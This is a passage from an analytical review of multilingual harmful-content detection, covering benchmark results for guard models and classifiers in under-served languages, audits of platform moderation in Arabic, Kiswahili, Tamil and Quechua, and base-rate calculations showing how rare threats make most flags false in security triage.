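| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
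| Romanised Hindi | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, the system scored reliably lower than native speakers, by 6 to 55 points on a 100-point scale. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was unusually low because annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 85 against the native speakers' 90, a difference small enough to be chance.

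In nine of the languages, the larger guard models did much better than the small Qwen3Guard: both had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small model. In Arabic the score only rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. A buyer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement and might assume it extended to Arabic.

PolyGuard's training data covered all eleven languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119, so official support for a language is weak evidence that a system reads it well. A shortage of text can't fully explain the Arabic result, since Arabic has plenty of text online and current models translate it well. Much of guard models' safety training data is machine-translated English, which may not show how Arabic speakers express contempt. But the same models did well in Polish, so translated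 data is at best part of the explanation.

### Why a low false alarm rate can mean that a system reads nothing

A system can have a low false alarm rate because it detects very little. In Arabic, the word list flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences, but it also missed all of the implicit hate. In romanised Hindi, it matched no words. Judged by false alarm rates alone, the list would seem to treat Arabic and Hindi speakers most fairly.

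The list's errors depended on how many of a language's words it contained. In English, where its coverage was best, it flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the implicit hate. In Polish, it flagged only 13.6% but missed 85%. The few hateful sentences it caught mostly contained the name of a group, such as "black" or "gay", and those names also caused many of its false alarms. Adding words therefore reduced one error only by increasing the other. Restoring very common words to the English list reduced the share of hate it missed to 45.7%, but raised the share of harmless sentences it flagged to 70.2%.

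A simple way to detect this problem is to compare how often a system flags harmful and harmless sentences. If the two rates are nearly equal, a flag is almost no evidence that a sentence is harmful. Each cell below gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful ones.

| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7%, 39.3% | 4.3%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
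| Toxicity classifier | 51.8%, 57.9% | 43.9%, 48.3% | 57.7%, 81.4% |
| Small Qwen3Guard | 41.3%, 85.0% | 43.4%, 50.3% | 22.7%, 27.9% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard | 26.2%, 91.4% | 28.7%, 36.6% | 19.9%, 22.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7%, 99.3% | 69.0%, 84.1% | 56.7%, 60.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard hardly distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones in romanised Hindi. It flagged 22.9% of the hateful sentences and 19.9% of the harmless ones, its lowest rate for harmless sentences in any language. In English it flagged 91.4% of the hateful sentences and 26.2% of the harmless ones.

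The toxicity classifier, an older kind of system, was the best of the five in romanised Hindi, although it still flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. Software can therefore read Hindi in Latin letters, and the guard models' failure may come from their training. An agency that compared the systems only in English would have chosen one of the guard models.

PolyGuard made both errors in Arabic. It flagged 69.0% of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hate, compared with at most 5.7% in the nine languages it handled better. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one community suffering both harms. The evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic is fairly strong, but the evidence that it raises more false alarms is weaker, because by their own calculation the differences in its false alarm rates across the eleven languages were no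 larger than chance would produce.

### How far the eleven-language results reach

The test measures whether a system can tell hateful messages from harmless ones in difficult cases, so the 69.0% figure doesn't mean that PolyGuard would flag most Arabic messages. Nearly all real messages are about things like dinner or work, and few resemble hate as closely as the test sentences do. Explicit threats would also be easier to catch than implicit contempt. Difficult cases matter in triage because an analyst's queue contains many of them, but they are a small part of everything an agency collects.

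The guard models were also used outside their intended purpose, which is to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe under policies that cover far more than hate. A sentence that quotes abuse might be unsafe under such a policy even if its writer disapproves of the abuse. The false alarm rate also depends on the threshold for a flag. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the researchers didn't count as a flag. Counting it would have raised the small model's false alarm rate to between 78% and 85% in ten of the languages.

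The implicit hateful sentences in each language come from only about 20 templates, with different groups filled in, so a model that misclassifies one template can get several test sentences wrong. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the number of sentences suggests. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of the models may have been trained on it, which would inflate their scores.

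None of the eleven standard languages is low-resource in the usual sense, although romanised Hindi has relatively little training text. The researchers therefore expect larger gaps in languages such as Tigrinya, but they didn't measure them. They also didn't test a large general-purpose model, so the results don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

All three authors have links to Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs the company, Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston is a senior adviser. Tuteliq would benefit if buyers believed that existing systems rely too much on words. The authors disclose this, tested none of Tuteliq's products, and published their code and every system's outputs, so other researchers can check the numbers.

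### Tweets in 15 African languages

Sentences invented from templates make it easy to control what differs between two cases, but they don't reflect how people write. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) contains real tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Tigrinya. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral.

To collect tweets, the team first used a list of words that native speakers considered hateful or abusive, but most of the Hausa tweets it returned were neutral. One reason was the word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A reviewer who speaks the right language but comes from another region could also misjudge such words.

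The researchers compared GPT-4o with AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model designed for African languages. They trained the smaller model on thousands of the labelled tweets and gave GPT-4o only 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the overall score is the average across the three classes.

| Language | Small model, overall | GPT-4o, overall | Small model, hate only | GPT-4o, hate only |
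|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| Hausa | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Amharic | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Tigrinya | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Somali | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Yoruba | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |

The small model scored higher overall than GPT-4o in 12 of the 15 languages, which shows how much a few thousand local examples can help. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

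With only 150 hateful tweets in the whole Yoruba collection, the small model barely learned to recognise hate in that language. An agency training its own threat classifier would face a similar problem, because it may have many harmless messages in Somali or Yoruba but very few confirmed threats.

A few labelled examples improved GPT-4o's scores in some languages. Five labelled tweets raised its average score in Tigrinya from 45.8 to 61.1, but even 20 made almost no difference in Hausa.

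Some of the errors reflect disagreement among the annotators. They agreed least in Somali and Tigrinya, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 in Zulu. Muhammad and colleagues advise keeping native or near-native speakers involved in any system built on their data, because the risk of false alarms is high.

### Contrast tests in Southeast Asia

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and combines these tests with an earlier suite that includes Malay and Tamil. Unlike Sabadin and colleagues, Ng and colleagues tested some large general-purpose models. The F1 scores below are for models without extra training on hate speech.

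| Model | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Tagalog | Thai | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Google's Gemini | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Pangea | 68.3 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 56.8 |

The model made a bigger difference than the language. DeepSeek's best score was lower than o3's worst. DeepSeek and Pangea scored lowest in Tagalog, which the paper names as the hardest language, but o3 and Gemini did worse in Thai than in Tagalog. Pangea's developers left Tagalog out of its multilingual training, which probably explains its Tagalog score.

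These scores can overstate performance. About two-thirds of the generated test sentences are hateful, so if the F1 score covers only the hateful class, as it often does, a system that flagged every sentence would score about 81. A score in the high 70s could therefore come from a system with many false alarms.

Most models did well on direct threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it, and they also struggled with negated hate. For triage, this suggests that a model can often recognise an explicit threat in Thai or Tagalog but may also flag the person who reports it. For example, it may flag someone who writes to a tip line that a neighbour has promised to kill Muslims, because the report has to repeat the neighbour's words.

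Training open models on labelled social media posts usually improved their scores in Tagalog, where the regional model SEA-LION rose from 58.4 to 74.0. But it made some models worse in other languages, with Gemma falling from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. An agency that trains a model to improve one language should retest it in the others. Scores on messages that condemned hate often stayed below chance, probably because the training posts contained few examples of them.

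Ng and colleagues also used a language model to write more colloquial test sentences. On these, o3's score in Tagalog dropped from 82.6 to 74.8 and Gemini's from 78.5 to 64.1. Slang may explain part of the drop, but bad test sentences may too, since only 61 of 100 Tagalog sentences passed a check by native speakers. The suite has no sentences that deliberately mix Tagalog and English, although many Filipinos write that way.

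### The joint test by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) describes a test run by government AI institutes and led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This differs from testing how well models recognise harmful messages, because a model can refuse to help with a dangerous request in Swahili and still be bad at deciding whether a stranger's message in Swahili is a threat.

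The exercise is more relevant as a lesson in how to run such tests. According to slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, it covered ten languages and two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The slides list three difficulties: inherently subjective scoring, imperfect translations of the test material, and the limits of automatic evaluation. Anyone who tests a triage system by translating English examples and having another model grade the answers will face all three.

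### When translating first works better

Meta's study *Translate, then Detect* found that translating messages before classifying them beat direct classifiers without similar training data in 13 of 16 languages, but that count makes translation look more dependable than it is. In four of the 13 languages, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both methods had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they ranked messages worse than guessing. All four test sets come from a single collection of Indian-language comments, whose Hindi set also scored below 0.5. This pattern could mean that the labels or scores were reversed somewhere, in which case direct classification would have won in all four languages.

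If the languages in which both methods scored below 0.5 are excluded, translation still scored higher in nine of the remaining ten, but none of those ten is clearly low-resource. Translation scored much higher in Ukrainian (0.85 against 0.64) and lower only in Levantine Arabic (0.89 against 0.92).

Translating messages before classifying them is more accurate than classifying them directly when translation errors reduce accuracy less than the direct classifier's lack of suitable training examples. Training the direct classifier on similar messages removes much of that disadvantage, which explains why translation was then the better method less often. In low-resource languages, translation errors and the lack of examples are both severe, which may be why translation helped less there.

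Amharic is a possible exception. It had the least text of the 17 languages in the study, yet translating the texts before classifying them gave an AUC of 0.99, higher than in Spanish or German. A classifier trained on similar Amharic data reached only 0.88. The translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model not known for handling Amharic well. The result may be real, but a score that high could also mean that the classifier picked up an accidental difference between the toxic and harmless texts.

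The study also had Llama 3.1 8B judge directly whether messages were toxic. Ordinary classifiers given English translations were more accurate than Llama in six of the seven lowest-resource languages. The classifiers had been trained on many labelled comments, while Llama had only a short instruction. Translating the messages first also made Llama more accurate in six of those seven languages, which suggests that it handled rough English better than the original languages. Results from one small 2024 model don't show how well today's best models would do, though an agency may choose a small model to save money.

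Extra training on translation made Llama refuse toxic text less often in every language. Human readers checked a small sample and found that the retrained model had translated every message. However, the retraining improved detection mainly in well-resourced languages and sometimes worsened it in low-resource ones.

Detecting toxicity may also depend less on translation quality than detecting threats does. An English classifier can often recognise an abusive message from one correctly translated insult, even when the rest is garbled. To recognise a threat, a system may need a translation that preserves who will do what to whom, and any negation.

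### Sorting posts from cybercrime forums

*Lost in Translation* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the translation benchmark of the same name, is the closest of these tests to security work. It uses posts from underground forums in Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, where people trade hacking tools and stolen accounts.

Cybercrime experts who were native speakers first compared four translation systems on 400 posts per language, without knowing which system had produced each translation. They rated GPT-4 the most reliable, although no system handled slang consistently. Automatic quality scores did not match the experts' judgements or one another. Each language had only one expert, so the ranking partly reflects individual taste.

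The researchers then tested whether translation makes posts harder to classify. In one task, a program had to decide what kind of cybercrime, if any, a post was about. In the other, it had to predict whether the links or files mentioned in a post were malicious.

| Task | Original language (F1) | GPT-4 translation (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime, Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type of crime, German | 0.91 | 0.92 |
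| Malicious links or files, five languages together | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Translation made almost no difference. The second task's labels came from antivirus scans rather than anyone's opinion of the writer, so they are close to the verified answers that tests of threat detection usually lack. But about two-thirds of its posts were malicious, far more than in a real stream of messages. The combined score could also hide a weak result in Arabic or Vietnamese.

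Mischinger and colleagues conclude that translation could enable research in low-resource languages. This is plausible, but their evidence on types of crime comes only from Spanish and German, so we can infer little from it about languages such as Somali.

GPT-4 was less reliable at classifying the posts itself. Its F1 score on the original posts was 0.74 in Spanish and 0.89 in German, below the scores of the programs trained on human labels. It labelled 162 to 183 posts "identity theft", depending on how the researchers set up the task, while human annotators gave 61 posts that label. GPT-4 applied it to a request for a fake degree certificate and to a discussion of how to collect parcels anonymously. The annotators labelled both "none" because neither matched the study's cybercrime categories. The annotators had also disagreed among themselves on about a third of the disputed identity theft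 posts.

GPT-4 made errors in the other direction too. In one version of the test, it misclassified 438 posts, and 223 of these were posts about bots or malware that it had marked as not criminal. Some mistakes came from missing context. For example, one reply in a discussion about malware said that a proposed setup wouldn't work. GPT-4 marked it as not criminal because it wasn't given the earlier posts.

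Training an ordinary classifier on GPT-4's labels lowered its score from 0.85 to 0.61 in Spanish, but only from 0.91 to 0.88 in German, perhaps because most German posts belonged to the "none" category. An agency that saves money by using a language model to label its training messages could therefore build the model's errors into its next system.

One of the researchers labelled 300 posts per language using only the English translations. These labels matched the native speakers' labels on 89.6% of the Spanish posts and 96.3% of the German ones. Several disagreements were about intent. The researcher thought that a request for help setting up a tool, and a hacking challenge that its author presented as educational, were preparation for a crime. The native speakers saw neither as criminal.

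Mischinger and colleagues attribute these disagreements to posts that were ambiguous in any language. They may be right, since the same reader also interpreted a post about a bot on the forum as more innocent than the native speakers did. But only one person read the translations, so the study can't separate the effect of the translation from that person's judgement.

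## Audits of platform moderation in under-served languages

Social media companies use software to look for harmful posts in dozens of languages, and outsiders have examined some of the results. This moderation is the closest large-scale comparison to government triage because the steps are similar. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes a Facebook tool that scores posts by how likely they are to break the company's rules on terrorism. Posts with high scores go to specialised reviewers first, and the tool can remove a post automatically when its confidence is high enough.

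Platform moderation differs from security triage mainly in what happens after a flag. A platform usually removes the post or restricts the account, whereas in 2017 Israeli police arrested the man who wrote "good morning". Users can also appeal against a removal, and each successful appeal leaves a record of a false alarm. Someone an agency flags by mistake may never find out. Appeals are still an incomplete record of errors, because many users don't appeal and because an appeal can't reveal a harmful post that the software missed.

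### BSR's review of Arabic and Hebrew posts

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by the platforms' owner, Meta, called for an independent examination. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

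BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, looked at individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases. It called wrongful removals and penalties "over-enforcement" and failures to act on posts that broke the rules "under-enforcement". These correspond to false alarms and misses. Both errors occurred in both languages, but not equally.

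| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals and penalties | More per user | Fewer per user |
| Missed violations | Some, including incitement against Israelis | More |
| Software to detect hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | Possibly unfamiliar with the dialect | Fluent, but too few |

Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew, so its automated detection of violations was more extensive in Arabic. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days during the crisis, it had up to ten times the usual number of cases and too few reviewers in both languages.

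BSR thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The classifiers had learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect. If a reviewer misreads a harmless Palestinian phrase, the mistake becomes a training example and the classifier repeats it. BSR presented this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and did not test it. Open guard models later proved weak in Arabic too, but they are different software from the classifiers BSR discussed.

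Some of the difference came from Meta's rules rather than from misreading Arabic. The rules against praising dangerous organisations partly follow US terrorism law, and Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break them just by discussing local politics. Even a classifier that made no errors in Palestinian Arabic would have flagged such posts. Violations also carried especially steep penalties.

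In one of the clearest errors, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

A comparison of wrongful removals per user can show a gap between languages even when the false alarm rate is the same. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write 4,000 harmless posts and have 20 wrongly removed, while 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 2,000 and have 10 wrongly removed. The Arabic speakers have twice as many wrongful removals per user, but the false alarm rate is 0.5% in both languages. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers but had no data on how often each group broke the rules.

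Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement. BSR judged the internal data too poor to publish in detail and stated that its review was not an audit. Even so, the overall pattern is fairly credible because Meta's staff and outside critics both described wrongful removals and missed violations.

### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, a US law and policy site, Meta agreed in 2022 to carry out ten and parts of four others, and said it would study whether six more were feasible. Meta declined to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media.

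In its final update in December 2025, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, and said it would take no further action on the other four. Meta had promised to carry out at least one of those 16 only in part.

The change most relevant to triage came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update gives no error rates from before or after the launch. The system depends on identifying dialects correctly, which is often hard in short posts.

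Meta dropped a plan to give more specific reasons for penalties in the areas where it didn't already do so. It also decided not to track how much hateful content targets each group, such as Jews or Muslims. It cited other priorities in both cases.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta estimates that the Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated into English as "martyr", has probably led to more removals on its platforms than any other word or phrase. The company treated the word as praise and removed every post that used it to refer to someone on its list of dangerous individuals.

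In 2024 the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* found that Meta's blanket ban on using the word "shaheed" for people it had designated as dangerous restricted free expression disproportionately. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word*, the Board explained that the word has several meanings and that people use it even about dangerous individuals in news reports, neutral commentary and academic discussion. The Board told Meta to end the ban.

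The fault was in Meta's rule rather than the software. A classifier could follow the rule perfectly and still remove a news report. A tester who labeled the test data by the same rule would count that removal as correct and report a low false alarm rate. An agency that treated *shaheed* as a sign of support for terrorism could make the same mistake and never see it in its test results.

Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* describes a narrower approach of removing posts with the word only when they also break another rule or contain signals of violence listed by the Board. Meta's early results suggested that this caught the most harmful posts without restricting speech too much. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, objects in *Shaheed* that the looser policy lets prohibited content stay up. This is a real drawback, because the narrower rule will miss some praise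 for attackers that contains none of the listed signals.

### Moderators and users in four languages

Over 18 months, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed moderators, company staff, content creators and activists. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

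| Language | Countries | People surveyed | Had posts removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22.4% |

These percentages show how many people remembered at least one removal or restriction, and some of those decisions were correct, so they are not false alarm rates. Among the 83 Tamil users who had lost posts or faced restrictions, 12 thought they had broken the rules, another 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them, and only one blamed a failure to understand Tamil. Moderators and company staff described language as a much bigger problem. Users see only that a post is gone, so a survey of users is good evidence of distrust but poor evidence of why posts were removed.

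The interviews are more useful for triage because they describe how reviewers worked. For the Maghrebi study, Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators, and held five focus groups. Moderators had to review posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a poor understanding of the language. Time pressure probably added to the mistakes, since a TikTok moderator reported judging about 170 videos a day in 20 to 60 seconds each.

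Content creators in the region also noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody involved in training could have spotted the problem. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

*Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on interviews with 23 people in Kenya and Tanzania. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans, who also had to judge Tanzanian posts. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. A former moderator described asking a quality analyst for help with Tanzanian posts, but the analyst was Kenyan too. If the analyst who grades decisions shares the moderators' misunderstandings, the company's accuracy figures will be too high.

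JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns each post to reviewers from the country where it was written. Many of the people Elswah interviewed praised the platform's moderation, but the study doesn't measure its accuracy. JamiiForums has about three million users a day, so its method might be too expensive for a much larger platform.

Reviewers of Tamil posts often couldn't read the original. Bhatia and Elswah (2025) interviewed 17 people for *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* and found that platforms sometimes translate posts into English automatically without telling reviewers the original language, so reviewers can't ask a speaker of that language to check the post. A policy lead at a US company admitted that the built-in translators were known to work badly for India's regional languages.

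A Tamil journalist told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms refused to remove Tamil messages saying "I'm going to kill you". When the journalist posted a screenshot of abuse to expose it, the platform removed the screenshot. This is one person's account, but it matches the controlled tests, in which systems often flagged people who quoted hate to condemn it.

About 63% of the Tamil users who had reported a post said that the report didn't help and the post stayed up. Bhatia and Elswah note that Meta has since decided to rely more on user reports and less on its own detection to enforce some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct. This will probably reduce false alarms from automated detection, but it gives more weight to reports, which most of these users had found ineffective.

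Some Quechua speakers said that platforms removed posts about Quechua people's rights, but many posts in Quechua seemed to go unmoderated. Former moderators said that harmful posts stayed up when a Quechua term had no Spanish equivalent, because the moderation rules were in Spanish. A company representative told researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised language technology researchers, who didn't think the software was ready.

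Some users took advantage of the gap by posting in Quechua what a platform would probably have removed in Spanish.

Some users change their spelling to keep platforms from wrongly removing their posts. In the Maghreb, some leave the dots off Arabic letters and add extra spaces, even in a greeting such as "blessed Friday". An agency that treats disguised spelling as suspicious would flag these people along with those who have something to hide.

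### Undetected incitement in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Two earlier investigations, both summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, described much more serious failures to detect harmful posts. In a 2018 review commissioned by Facebook, BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had spread such posts further.

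ICT4Peace's *Social Media Democracy and Conflict in South Asia* (2025) says that Facebook had two Burmese-speaking moderators for more than 20 million users in Myanmar. One Kenyan moderator had a target of 1,000 posts a day. At that pace, two people could review one post a day for every 10,000 users. Even if they made no mistakes, they would have missed nearly all harmful posts unless good software had chosen which posts they reviewed.

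Lack of language support was only part of the cause. ICT4Peace also blames Facebook's recommendation systems for fuelling hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before the 2017 genocide, in which 700,000 people fled. An intelligence agency that misses a threatening message doesn't recommend it to thousands of readers. However, outsiders could find the Facebook posts afterwards because they were visible to other people, while private messages that an agency had collected and left unread would be much harder for anyone to investigate.

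Neither investigation provides a miss rate, which would require knowing how many harmful posts there were in total.

### Why error rates by dialect are missing

To calculate a platform's error rates for a dialect, auditors need speakers of the dialect to judge random samples of flagged and unflagged posts. The CDT researchers had no access to such samples, so they could identify recurring problems, such as reviewers who didn't know the dialect, but couldn't count the resulting errors. BSR saw some of Meta's internal data, but Meta didn't know how common violations were in Israel and Palestine.

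Public benchmarks don't fill this gap. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. Only seven of those 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general ability. Many benchmarks also combine results into overall scores that hide differences between languages. Mustafa and Wu recommend reporting results separately for each language, testing dialects and mixed-language text, and giving false alarms as much attention as misses.

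Meta could now publish some of the missing figures for Arabic. Its routing system estimates each post's dialect, so the company could count successful appeals by dialect and ask speakers of each dialect to check a random sample of the posts it left up. An agency could check unflagged messages the same way, but it would also have to check a sample of the flagged ones, because most of the people it flags have no way to appeal.

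## Calculating how many flags are false when threats are rare

Even if an agency knew its error rates for Somali or Palestinian Arabic, it would also need the base rate, the share of messages that contain real threats, to calculate how many of its flags were right. In most streams of messages, real threats are so rare that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

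### The precision formula

Precision is true flags divided by all flags. To get the true flags as a share of all messages, multiply the base rate by the share of threats that the system catches. To get the false flags, multiply the harmless share of messages by the false alarm rate. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

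For the earlier table of 100 messages, the formula gives 8% ÷ (8% + 18%), or 31%, as before.

The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flagged message is a threat equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − *m*) ÷ *f*. A system that catches 90% of threats and flags 1% of harmless messages has a likelihood ratio of 90. A flag from this system is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, it raises them only to about 1 to 111.

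### A million messages

Suppose one million messages contain 100 real threats, a base rate of 0.01%. All the figures in this example are invented. The stronger system might be software working in a well-supported language, and the weaker one the same software working in a low-resource language.

| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
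| True flags | 90 | 60 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| False flags for each true one | 111 | 833 |

The stronger system classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but 99% of its flags are false. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% accuracy, though a system that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

These error rates are not especially pessimistic. Guard models flagged 20% to 69% of the harmless look-alikes in the eleven-language hate speech test, although ordinary messages are much easier to classify. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) discusses iBorderCtrl, a European project to detect lying travellers. Its test had a miss rate of 26.34% and a false alarm rate of 24.45%. If 100 travellers in a million were lying, a system with those rates would flag 74 of the liars and about 244,000 truthful travellers.

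Lie detectors raise the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people taking the same test. One group consists of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and the other of national security employees, 10 of them spies. The comparison assumes an accuracy equivalent to an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the Council's committee expected of real polygraphs. Depending on the threshold, 83% to 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, while 95% to 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent.

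The committee found that the base rate affects the number of false flags per true flag far more than accuracy or the threshold does. Its exact figures come from a simplified model, but it expected other plausible models to give results of the same order of magnitude, and the reasoning applies to any test of similar accuracy. A classifier can therefore do well on a test set that is half threats and still be wrong nearly every time it flags a message in real traffic, where threats are rare.

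AUC doesn't show how many flags are false because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, notes that the major studies validating risk scores for defendants awaiting trial typically report AUC but rarely report precision at the thresholds that courts use.

### Which speakers the false flags fall on

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one language makes up 5% of the million messages and has a 5% false alarm rate, while the rest have a 1% rate. If we ignore the few real threats, the system wrongly flags 2,500 of the 50,000 messages in that language and 9,500 of the other 950,000. About 21% of the false alarms therefore come from a language that makes up 5% of the messages.

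If threats are equally common in every language, and the miss rates match those in the table, a flag on a message in this language is also about seven times less likely to be right. An analyst who gives every flag the same weight will suspect speakers of this language more than the evidence justifies. Someone who sees only the count of flags by language might conclude that these speakers are more dangerous, when the count mostly reflects how badly the software classifies their messages.

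*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why requiring several suspicious signs before flagging someone protects innocent people less than it seems to. In one example, a system monitors 1,000 indicators, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that someone matches 15 particular indicators is almost zero, but if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people.

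A small difference in match rates between groups then becomes a large difference in flag rates. By the same formula, people with a 1% chance of matching each indicator would have an 8.4% chance of a flag, about 370 times the chance of those at 0.5%. Frequent mistranslation could plausibly double a speaker's accidental matches. The calculation treats the indicators as independent, but real ones often aren't, because one misread slang word can trigger several at once.

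### What it would take for half the flags to be right

With a 40% miss rate, the system finds 60 of the 100 threats. For half of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only 60 of the 999,900 harmless messages. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.006%, or one in 17,000. The weaker system's 5% rate is more than 800 times higher.

Governments have reported rates in this range, but not for reading messages. In a February 2018 press release, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the British Home Office announced software that could detect 94% of propaganda videos by Daesh, also known as Islamic State. It reported an accuracy of 99.995%, or 50 false flags per million random videos. If 100 videos in a million were propaganda, the precision would be about 65%.

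The software had an unusually distinctive target because its developer, ASI Data Science, trained it on official, highly produced videos from the group's media agencies. Threats in private messages share no such style. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* also showed that the false alarm rate came from a random sample, in which few videos would resemble propaganda. ASI's John Gibson did not know whether the software flagged footage of the Syrian war more often. A random sample is the right way to estimate the total number of false flags, but it can't show whether they fall mainly on a small group, such as journalists covering a war or speakers of one dialect.

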